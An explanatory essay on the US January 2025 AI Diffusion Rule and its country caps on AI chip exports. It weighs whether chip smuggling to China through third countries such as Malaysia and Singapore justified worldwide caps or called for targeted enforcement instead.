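# Chip smuggling through third countries as the reason for worldwide caps on AI chip exports

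## AI chip export controls and the January 2025 caps

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. AI chips here are processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI systems, and therefore subject to US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. The United States had tried since 2022 to keep such chips out of China, but some were still getting there, reportedly through places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The officials behind the new rule gave this leakage as one of their reasons for capping sales to countries that were not themselves the target. The caps were never applied. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them, and it formally withdrew them on 19 November 2026.

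Whether smuggling could justify limits on whole countries remains in dispute. Defenders of the caps argue that chips will be smuggled through whichever country has the loosest rules, so only a worldwide limit can work. Critics say the government should have pursued the specific smugglers and companies involved. A middle position, close to the policy Washington adopted in November 2026, would require licences only for the countries that smugglers are suspected of using.

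### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a high enough TPP for their area.

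The case for keeping these chips from China is mainly military. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal text of the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the findings behind the first controls: foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and watch their own citizens. China could also use the chips to improve its weapons design. BIS concluded that even small quantities mattered to such users, so it did not want merely to ration sales to China.

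A licence requirement at the American border would achieve little if buyers could freely resell the goods, so US law continues to apply to a chip after it leaves the country. The law covers three kinds of movement. If a company in Texas ships a rack of servers to Singapore, that is an export. If the Singapore buyer sends the rack on to Vietnam, that is a reexport, and the buyer may need US permission even though no American is involved any longer. If the buyer sells the rack to another firm in Singapore, that is an in-country transfer, which US rules can also cover. A Texas seller who knows that the Singapore buyer will pass the servers to Shenzhen needs the licence for China, whatever destination the paperwork lists.

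The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors. The United States controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment. Before 2025, whether the rule covered an AI chip depended largely on whether the chip was going to one of the groups of countries named by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The January 2025 rule extended that coverage to every destination.

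BIS can forbid a resale in Kuala Lumpur even if it has nobody there who would notice it.

### From a line around China to a worldwide rule

BIS issued its first controls on these chips on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send them to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, but nearly everyone else could buy them freely. The Entity List names firms and people to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

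A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to further countries in BIS's groups D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, and D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia as well as Vietnam. Part of the worry was that chips sold to these countries would end up in China. BIS also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Without that requirement, a Chinese cloud company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023 and has outlived the caps, as explained in a law firm's note on later guidance, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered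 Entities* (2026).

Under the 2023 changes, Singapore and Malaysia were in none of the three groups, so a seller could ship H100s to a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a licence, provided the company was not Chinese-owned and the seller did not know of any plan to send the chips on. A smuggler therefore needed a buyer that was not Chinese-owned and had a plausible story, and the offence came later, when the chips were shipped on.

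During 2024 BIS clarified these controls and extended them to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. In October it also created a way for data centres to be approved in advance. Approved operators, called validated end users, had to accept security conditions and inspection, but could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The January 2025 rule made heavy use of this system. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how simple restrictions on China and a handful of other countries had become a framework that governed who could import chips, how many, and under what conditions.

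### Diversion, transshipment and remote access

Public discussion of "smuggling" runs together several things that the law treats differently. Three invented cases show the distinctions.

Diversion means sending a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared or permitted. For example, a trading company in Malaysia might order servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and then fly them to Shenzhen. It would also be diverting the servers if it transferred them within Malaysia to a Chinese firm's subsidiary without the required licence.

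Transshipment is the movement of goods through one country on the way to another. For example, servers built in Taiwan might change ships in Singapore on their way to a bank in Australia. Ports depend on this trade, and it is legal unless it violates an export control. A large flow of chips through Singapore is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing until their next destination is known.

Remote access lets a Chinese company use advanced chips without moving them. For example, it can rent time on H100s in a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. This may trouble the officials who worry about smuggling, and for the same reasons, but nobody has diverted any chips. A limit on the number of chips in Malaysia could reduce the capacity available for rent there, while a customs inspection would find nothing wrong.

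### What the AI Diffusion Rule laid down

The January 2025 rule, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different places. Commentators speak of three tiers, which is accurate enough as shorthand, although the regulation itself has only lists of countries.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose firms it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could generally obtain chips without a licence or a cap, but they had to certify that they would not, without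 permission, transfer the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed countries, China and Russia among them, plus Macau. Here the rule left the existing strict policy alone. Officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that they started from a refusal and the applicant had to move them. (A year later BIS softened this for certain chips going to China and Macau, replacing the presumption with case-by-case review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).)

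The remaining countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into Tier 2. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, described the tier as ranging from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. It included 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, but the requirement was new for Switzerland, Singapore and Malaysia.

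For Tier 2, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a default cap of 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Officials would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then apply a policy of denial. Every Tier 2 country got the same cap, regardless of its population, economy or smuggling record. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country no longer counted. To keep the count accurate, applicants had to attach a purchase order, and most licences would lapse after a year.

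The cap was set in computing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them. Chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap.

A government could raise its country's cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the original, by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had given these assurances, but the list was empty when it was published.

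The cap also had a sizeable exemption. Any one buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that these small orders did not count toward the country's total. The chips had to go directly to the final owner, with no distributor in between. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not raise it by splitting an order among subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days and give notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Companies with Chinese or other Tier 3 parents could not use the exemption anywhere.

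Larger buyers could escape the country cap by becoming validated end users, of which the rule created two types.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in a Tier 1 country. This status suited the big American cloud companies because a single authorisation would let them build data centres across Tiers 1 and 2. In return, they could place no more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A US company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home, and could have placed up to 250,000 across Tier 2, with up to 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia.

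Companies from any country outside Tier 3 could become national validated end users, but each authorisation covered one country. Their limits were absolute amounts, rising from 633,000,000 TPP per company per country in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. BIS set this schedule to keep such a company about a year, or one generation, behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. An operator had to open its records and sites to review, report its chip inventory and customers twice a year, and explain how it could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between its machines and secure servers nearby. The guidelines also called for an arrangement between the operator's government and the US government.

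| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790,000,000 per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26,900,000 per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 | No |
| National validated end user | 633,000,000 in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
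| Universal validated end user | 25% of the company's total outside Tier 1, 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company | No |

The word "cap" is slightly misleading, because companies with validated status had allowances separate from their host country's. From the second quarter of 2025, a single national validated end user could have held more computing power than the default allowance for its entire country, and by 2027 more than six times that allowance. Several such companies could operate in the same country. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the example of an imaginary company, ABC, whose licensed purchases would count against the host country's allowance until it won validated status and received its own. The 790,000,000 figure limited the combined purchases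 of buyers BIS had not vetted.

Throughout, the rule considered where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered as well as where the company itself was located. A data centre in Germany could use the Tier 1 exception if its parent was German, but if its parent was in the United Arab Emirates, its supplier would have needed another legal route. A Chinese company's subsidiary faced the presumption of denial in any country, as it had since 2023. This headquarters test guards against foreign subsidiaries that are open about their ownership. It does much less against a buyer that hides who controls it, or one that is truly Malaysian and intends to resell the chips.

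The rule also covered the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed AI models. This part has little bearing on chip smuggling, but it helps explain the size of the allowances, because BIS was concerned with where such models could be trained as well as with diversion.

### From issue to rescission

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, effective that day, and published it in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some data centre security requirements.

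On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, records the announcement. BIS complained that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation, as quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and the agency promised something simpler.

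It took a year and a half, and in the meantime the text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still described this situation in the middle of 2026. Because the rule had rewritten older provisions, companies could not be sure which of those still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 headquarters requirement did.

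BIS formally ended the caps with an interim final rule that it published and put into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips and an exception for manufacturers. It replaces the caps with licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and adds a control on remote access.

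The caps never applied, so nobody can measure their effect on smuggling. Any judgement of the caps has to be based on how the known schemes worked and what the rule would have required of the people running them.

### What would justify a cap as a remedy for diversion

A country cap limits the combined purchases of all unvetted buyers in a country, but diversion is carried out by particular people, such as a company that invents a customer or a freight agent who changes the labels on a crate. A Swiss bank would have faced the same default limits as a shell company in Kuala Lumpur that meant to break the law.

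The AI Diffusion Rule combined a licence requirement with a numerical limit, and the evidence might support one without the other. Under the licence requirement, an official would have reviewed larger orders from unvetted buyers and could have refused them after asking who the buyer was. The numerical limit would have applied even if the official was satisfied with the buyer. Someone could accept that smuggling justified requiring licences in many more countries and still see no reason to refuse a trustworthy buyer because other buyers in its country had already ordered 50,000 chips.

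Worldwide caps make sense as a remedy for smuggling only if diverted chips add enough to China's computing power to justify restricting about 120 countries. The case is much stronger if smugglers have shown that they can switch countries quickly, because a list of suspect countries would then always be out of date. If the chips instead went through a few firms in two or three places, smuggling would give little reason to limit exports to Switzerland. The rule would also have to be able to catch the schemes smugglers actually use, which is not obvious when a buyer could take 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Narrower methods, such as inspections and prosecutions, would have to have failed for some reason other than a shortage of staff and money.

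Much of what is now public about chip smuggling came out after January 2025. It can help settle whether the caps would have worked, but the officials who wrote them had to decide based on what they knew at the time.

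## The argument that diversion required worldwide caps

Defenders of the January 2025 caps argued that chips would be smuggled to China through any country where buyers could order them freely, and that the United States could not monitor all those buyers. Caps, they argued, would at least limit the number of chips available to smuggle. The fullest versions of this argument came from outside the government. BIS wrote little about smuggling when it explained the caps.

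### What officials wrote

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, which explains the reasons for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned the risk of diversion many times but gave only one sentence of evidence for it. In that sentence, BIS cited published reports it considered credible, which had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries in a range of places without controls to buy controlled chips. BIS did not estimate how many chips had reached China or name a country they had passed through.

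That sentence was part of the case for requiring a licence everywhere. BIS argued that worldwide licensing would let it examine any suspicious sale and know where the chips were, who had them and what they were for. All it wrote about the country caps themselves was that they would "limit the risk of diversion" and encourage data centre operators to seek validated status. It did not explain how it arrived at the figure of 790,000,000 TPP.

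The subsidiaries also don't fit the argument for worldwide caps well. Since November 2023, any company with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy these chips anywhere in the world. Any chips the subsidiaries bought before then came through a gap that BIS had since closed, and any they bought later broke a rule that BIS was failing to enforce.

The White House wrote even less in its fact sheet. It said the rule would build on earlier controls by "thwarting smuggling, closing other loopholes, and raising AI security standards", and mentioned diversion once more in describing national validated end users. The paragraph on the country cap did not mention smuggling, and presented the 50,000-chip limit as a way to ensure that foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses could get American technology.

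The officials who announced the rule differed in emphasis. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries, and to counter "serious circumvention". Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, spoke of "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world" and did not mention diversion to China.

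BIS had spent a year studying the question with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, so officials may well have known more about smuggling than they published. But the published reasons did not show how large a problem the caps were meant to solve.

### From leaks to a limit

Barath Harithas, a senior fellow at CSIS, explained how a cap was supposed to help. He called it an admission of "the practical limits of enforcement". Since the United States could not police every point in the supply chain, it would reduce the flow of chips so that less surplus could reach China. Harithas was explaining the policy more than endorsing it, and had serious doubts about its effects. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, strongly supported the policy in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which it sent to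 BIS in April 2025.

Taken together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Smugglers are getting enough chips into China to matter.
2. Officials cannot watch every reseller and data centre.
3. If the United States restricts sales to some countries, smugglers will buy in others.
4. A limit on total sales restricts how much smugglers can take, even if nobody catches them.
5. Companies and governments that want more chips than the limit allows will accept security checks to get them.

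Deciding how much smuggling is "enough to matter" takes judgement as well as facts about the amount. Anthropic cited a press report of several smuggling operations that regularly handled deals of more than $100 million, and a Singapore fraud prosecution over $390 million of servers. It argued that this trade showed American chips were critical to Chinese AI, and described computing power as China's major bottleneck. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint.

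Some of Anthropic's other examples were weak. It described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. That is about $226 a chip, while an H100 cost around $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so few if any of these can have been AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where the caps did not apply. In another example, a smuggler used a false pregnancy bump to hide Intel processors made for ordinary computers.

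The claim that officials cannot keep watch is also partly factual. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries and exploiting thin staffing and poor coordination among American agencies. The number of sites from which chips could disappear was also growing, because cloud companies want cheap power and quick construction. According to CSIS, Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

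The case for worldwide caps also depends on the further judgement that enforcement would fall short even with more funding from Congress. Anthropic wanted both the caps and more money for BIS. Those positions are consistent, but every improvement in enforcement weakens the case for restricting buyers who have done nothing wrong.

The argument for worldwide caps depends on the prediction that smugglers will move to countries without controls. A shell company is cheap to register, and one in Bangkok may work as well as one in Kuala Lumpur. BIS had already added countries to its controls once, in 2023, and Singapore and Malaysia were still open. On this view, smugglers can use any list of suspect countries to choose where to go next. Shipping records and court cases can help to show whether they have moved in this way.

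This also gives defenders an answer to the complaint that capping a country with no history of smuggling makes no sense. A country that never comes near its cap loses little by having one, and the limit is already in place if smugglers arrive. Harithas reported a similar defence, that the caps would affect only a handful of countries because most of the world's data centres were in the United States and Tier 1. He replied that the handful included Malaysia, India, Indonesia and the Gulf states, which were counting heavily on having the chips.

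### How much a ceiling would hold back

The number of chips lost to diversion is the number sold multiplied by the share that smugglers divert. Inspections and prosecutions reduce the share, while a cap reduces the number sold. A cap therefore appeals to people who no longer expect enforcement to reduce the share.

Suppose buyers in one country would order 200,000 H100s under ordinary licences, and smugglers would divert a tenth of them, or 20,000. If a cap limited sales to 50,000 and smugglers still diverted a tenth, they would get 5,000. Even if every licensed buyer were a smuggler, no more than 50,000 chips could be diverted from licensed sales.

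But the smugglers' share might grow. Harithas expected each country's allowance to be used on a first-come, first-served basis, and a smuggler whose customer in China will pay well over the normal price has a strong reason to buy early. In the example, if smugglers took 40 per cent of the smaller total, they would still get their 20,000 chips, and only honest buyers would get fewer.

The ceiling also applied to each country separately. With about 120 countries in Tier 2, the default caps added up to some six million H100s over three years. Nobody expected sales on that scale, but separate caps meant that a smuggler who found Malaysia's allowance used up could try Thailand's. If smugglers move between countries as easily as defenders of the caps say, separate limits would contain them poorly. A single limit for all of Tier 2 would have fitted the argument better, though about 120 governments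 would then have competed for the same chips.

Small orders, up to 1,700 H100s a year for each company, needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. Ten companies that each bought the maximum from 2025 to 2027 would have received 51,000 H100s, about as many as the default cap for an entire country.

### The cap as a bargaining tool

Incentives are a better reason for a numerical cap. If BIS required licences but usually granted them, a data centre company would have little reason to open its records or let inspectors in. Under the caps, a company that accepted those conditions could get its own, larger allowance, and governments had a similar reason to give assurances. CSIS described the intended result as "narrow, auditable corridors" through which most advanced chips would travel.

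A cap might also have given governments their own reason to oppose smuggling. BIS planned to count the chips it licensed against a country's cap and to stop counting those that left the country. Smugglers would be unlikely to report that chips had left, so smuggled chips would have kept using up the country's allowance. Harithas expected governments to start deciding for themselves which projects should get the chips, and a ministry rationing chips among its own universities and companies is likely to ask why a newly registered trading firm wants 2,000 of them.

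This argument rests on a prediction about how governments respond to pressure, and it works only where the limit is tight enough to inconvenience them. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion by Harithas's estimate. A country with no plans to buy that many would have had no reason to bargain for a higher limit. Countries that did want more might have bargained or looked for another supplier. Harithas thought that some of the richer ones would cooperate at first while jointly developing their own less advanced chips outside American control, and he warned that the policy could prove "too heavy-handed and self-defeating".

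### What a second limit adds when smuggling is already illegal

One objection is that smugglers already break the law. Another regulation would not deter someone willing to lie about where a server is going, so a cap would burden everyone else.

Defenders can reply that the new limit would have worked mostly through companies that obey the law. Nvidia, server makers and large distributors do not want to lose their right to export. Before 2025 they could usually sell to a Malaysian company without asking BIS, and any crime happened later and abroad, where American officials were unlikely to see it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a large order from an unvetted buyer would have needed a licence first. The seller would have had to submit a purchase order naming the buyer, which would have put any lie on file before the chips shipped, and an official could have asked why a company with no data centre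 wanted thousands of them.

The cap would then have applied even when the official believed the lie. Banks limit daily cash withdrawals for a similar reason. Theft is already illegal, but the limit reduces how much a thief can withdraw with a stolen card, although it does not help catch the thief. The limit also restricts honest customers, because the bank cannot tell in advance whose card will be stolen.

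This is a good answer to the claim that a second limit would add nothing, but it depends mostly on the licence requirement, which makes the seller wait while an official reviews the sale. The numerical limit matters only if that review fails, and neither applied to small orders. For those, BIS would have received the buyer's certificate, which might have helped an investigator later, but a smuggler could already have had the chips.

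Anthropic asked BIS to lower the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could order without review, pointing out that the existing limit of 1,700 H100s allowed an order of about $40 million. It did not propose a new limit, leaving that to the government committee that approves validated end users.

Although Anthropic was the caps' most enthusiastic supporter, it also asked BIS to change the caps themselves so that they distinguished more carefully between Tier 2 countries. It wanted countries with strong data centre security and export controls to be able to move up a tier. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to meet three conditions before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Their governments would have to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from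 working with the Chinese military.

Anthropic opposed any pause while BIS made such changes. It noted that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States began to require licences for them. Those orders were legal, so they are evidence of stockpiling, not smuggling, but they suggest that buyers act quickly when they expect a restriction.

### The aims that had little to do with smuggling

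Earlier controls were based on the finding that even a small number of chips could help the Chinese military. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a different risk, the spread of very large clusters of chips to countries that were not themselves adversaries. It wanted the clusters that could train the most advanced models to be where the risk of diversion or misuse was low. Tier 2 buyers could have enough chips to develop, in its words, "any AI models short of the frontier".

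BIS wanted the caps partly because it hoped to learn what each new generation of models could do, and to develop safety measures, before the largest clusters spread around the world. That was a reason to slow down even buyers who would not divert their chips.

The caps were also meant to influence where the industry would grow. The White House wrote that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". Anthropic argued that there were not enough chips or electrical components to build at full speed both at home and abroad, and that other countries were offering enormous subsidies. It warned that without limits, America could find itself relying on foreign data centres within three to five years, much as it had come to rely on China for solar panels and batteries. Anthropic defended worldwide licensing as the answer to shell companies, but it wanted the caps, together with the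 requirement for American firms to keep half their computing power at home, to ensure that the new data centres were built in America and owned by American firms. Anthropic also had a commercial interest here, as it complained in the same document that American AI developers could not get enough computing power.

The controls on model weights were a separate protection against theft. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that BIS said no openly published model was known to have passed. BIS was stricter about weights than about chips because, unlike a chip, a set of weights needs to be stolen only once before anyone can copy it and send it anywhere. This gave BIS another reason to care where the largest clusters were, since a model's weights are created on the machines that train it.

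BIS was also concerned about remote access, specifically the renting of large clusters to train advanced models. It put no new restrictions on most other remote access, such as using American models through an app or a programming interface. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A cap on chip exports to Malaysia could have reduced the number of chips available to such a tenant, which action against smugglers would not have done.

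Outside experts also saw the rule as an attempt to shape the whole AI industry. On the day BIS issued it, Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an effort to set export and security terms for the market that would produce the most powerful AI systems. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing power, asked in the subtitle of RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States.

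### Whether diversion alone leads to these caps

The risk of smuggling alone could reasonably justify worldwide licensing, and perhaps low limits for countries where chips were known to be disappearing. It is a much weaker reason for setting the same cap for every country in Tier 2.

One difficulty with the argument is how BIS divided countries into tiers. Choosing Tier 1 countries for their steps against diversion makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, but BIS's other test, shared security interests, has nothing to do with whether a chip will be smuggled into China. Harithas suspected that BIS had left some friendly countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia out of Tier 1 because it saw them as diversion risks. That might explain why Poland had a cap, but not why its default cap was the same as Malaysia's.

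The rule would have made buying easier for companies in some countries that BIS already distrusted. Companies in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any of these chips since 2023. Under the new rule they could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without one. BIS justified this exemption by saying that such quantities were well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. That is a sensible answer to concerns about a rival AI laboratory in the Gulf, but as an answer to smuggling it is hard to reconcile with the finding that even small quantities are useful to the Chinese military.

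The limits on the big American cloud companies are the hardest to explain as a measure against smuggling. To become universal validated end users, these companies had to meet strict security requirements and account for their chips, so their data centres were among the least likely places for chips to go missing. Yet BIS would still have barred them from putting more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country. If the only aim had been to keep chips away from smugglers, it would have made sense to let Microsoft or Google build freely in Malaysia, since the chips they held would not be available to less careful companies.

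## The argument for targeted enforcement instead

Critics objected that the caps would burden lawful buyers in order to stop smuggling, and thought the government should pursue the smugglers instead. Few of them wanted China to have advanced AI chips, and some accepted that smuggling was a serious problem.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, came closest to arguing for targeted enforcement instead of caps. *Export Controls on AI Chips* called the problem of chips reaching American rivals through third countries "quite real", but argued that the rule failed to address it in a targeted way. It said the United States had for decades aimed its export controls at particular users and uses, while the caps would limit nearly everyone.

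### What the critics had at stake

Many of the loudest objections came from companies that sell chips or rent out computing power. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule, and that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States. In its January 2025 statement, Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would do nothing for American security, but did not mention smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) did not mention smuggling either, and complained that officials had barely consulted the industry and were "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

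These companies know better than most outsiders how servers are sold, and their commercial motive does not make them wrong. But the caps were partly meant to stop smuggling, so a seller that dismisses them as useless for security without discussing smuggling has not answered the argument for the caps.

Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, called worries about diversion "unfounded" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), arguing that suppliers control their chips tightly and that most chips end up in systems that are hard to use for anything else. A month later, in *America Last* (2025), he added that a cloud provider owns the chips its customers use and knows exactly where they are. That is a good reason to doubt that smugglers get their chips from Oracle's data centres, but it doesn't apply to a trading company that buys servers outright and sends them to China.

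Microsoft was more moderate. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, it asked the new administration to keep the rule's security requirements for data centres, which it thought would reduce diversion, and to give the Commerce Department enough resources to enforce them. It wanted to remove only the limits on quantity. Microsoft acknowledged its own interest in this change, as it had data centres in Tier 2 countries and customers there had begun to worry about future supply. Its proposal was broader than targeted enforcement, since even data centres that had never lost a chip would have had to meet the security requirements. BIS had borrowed these requirements from the US government's rules for its own sensitive data, and Glueck criticised them as expensive and unsuited to commercial data centres abroad.

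The critics had no agreed alternative. ITIF and Oracle both wanted controls on only the largest clusters, which ITIF put at 100,000 to 400,000 chips. Few companies can build clusters that large, and some of these clusters are visible in satellite images. Such controls might have served BIS's aim of keeping the most advanced training close to home, but they would have done little to stop smuggling. Small orders can escape them and still add up to a large cluster once the servers are in China, as Grunewald and Fist (2025) noted in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

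### Going after the people who divert chips

The case for targeted enforcement is stronger because a few companies dominate the trade. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market and sells largely through companies that build its chips into servers. In its comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) argued that whoever supplies a data centre has to understand what the customer will do with the equipment, how it will connect the machines and how much power it has. The manufacturer therefore usually knows the final user, even if a distributor handles the sale. If so, the information needed to spot a false customer is already available when the order comes in, and a national cap does not add to that information.

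Grunewald and Fist were less confident. They described servers passing through several layers of distributors and resellers, and said the law gives exporters an incentive to know as little as possible about where chips end up. One smuggler said he got thousands of chips through "strong personal relationships" with sales staff at server makers. Both accounts can be true, because a manufacturer can know the declared customer's name, address and power supply without knowing that the customer is a front.

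Later work supports the claim that investigators can identify many of those involved. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, linked current smuggling routes to purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia and the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. But that company was already under American scrutiny, and restricted chips were still reaching China.

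Defenders of the caps can reply that the names of smuggling companies usually become known too late. Grunewald and Fist estimated that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing its crimes can take years. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, said they thought the caps were a response to this problem. They wrote that Washington first restricted named Chinese companies, with mixed results, because those companies bought through unlisted firms and third countries.

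That history is good evidence against relying on lists of Chinese buyers. It is weaker evidence against requiring sellers to check their customers or punishing sellers that ignore signs of smuggling, because the United States had done much less of either.

### Countries with no reported cases

Glueck pointed out that two government threat reports cited in BIS's draft did not name Portugal as a country of concern. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because neither report was likely to list smuggling routes. One was the intelligence agencies' annual survey of threats to the United States, and the other was about AI and weapons of mass destruction.

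Reports of actual smuggling are a better test. Grunewald and Fist named Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia as places where diversion had reportedly or probably happened. Japan and Taiwan were in Tier 1 and had no cap, while Switzerland, Poland and Portugal, which were not on the list, would have been capped. Even if reporters had missed several other transit countries, the smuggling routes would have involved only a small fraction of the 120 or so countries in Tier 2.

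BIS also changed the list of exempt countries shortly before publishing the rule. The draft that ITIF and Oracle saw exempted 20 countries, including Poland and Switzerland, but BIS then removed those two. Glueck questioned what they had done wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained about the treatment of NATO members such as Poland and Czechia. It said more than 20 NATO members were in Tier 2, but the correct number was 19.

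To defenders of the caps, the lack of reported cases may mean only that nobody has looked. Grunewald and Fist wrote similarly of smuggling in general that a lack of detailed data "does not necessarily prove its absence". BIS has few inspectors abroad, and journalists tend to investigate places where they already have a lead. Smugglers may also have had no reason to use Lisbon while they could buy freely in Kuala Lumpur.

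Smuggling routes have appeared quickly before. After Russia invaded Ukraine, imports from American chip companies rose enormously in Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan, according to a Senate staff report that Grunewald and Fist cited. Anyone judging those countries by their earlier record would not have expected the increase. But they had close trade links with Russia or a border with it, and Portugal has no such connection to China.

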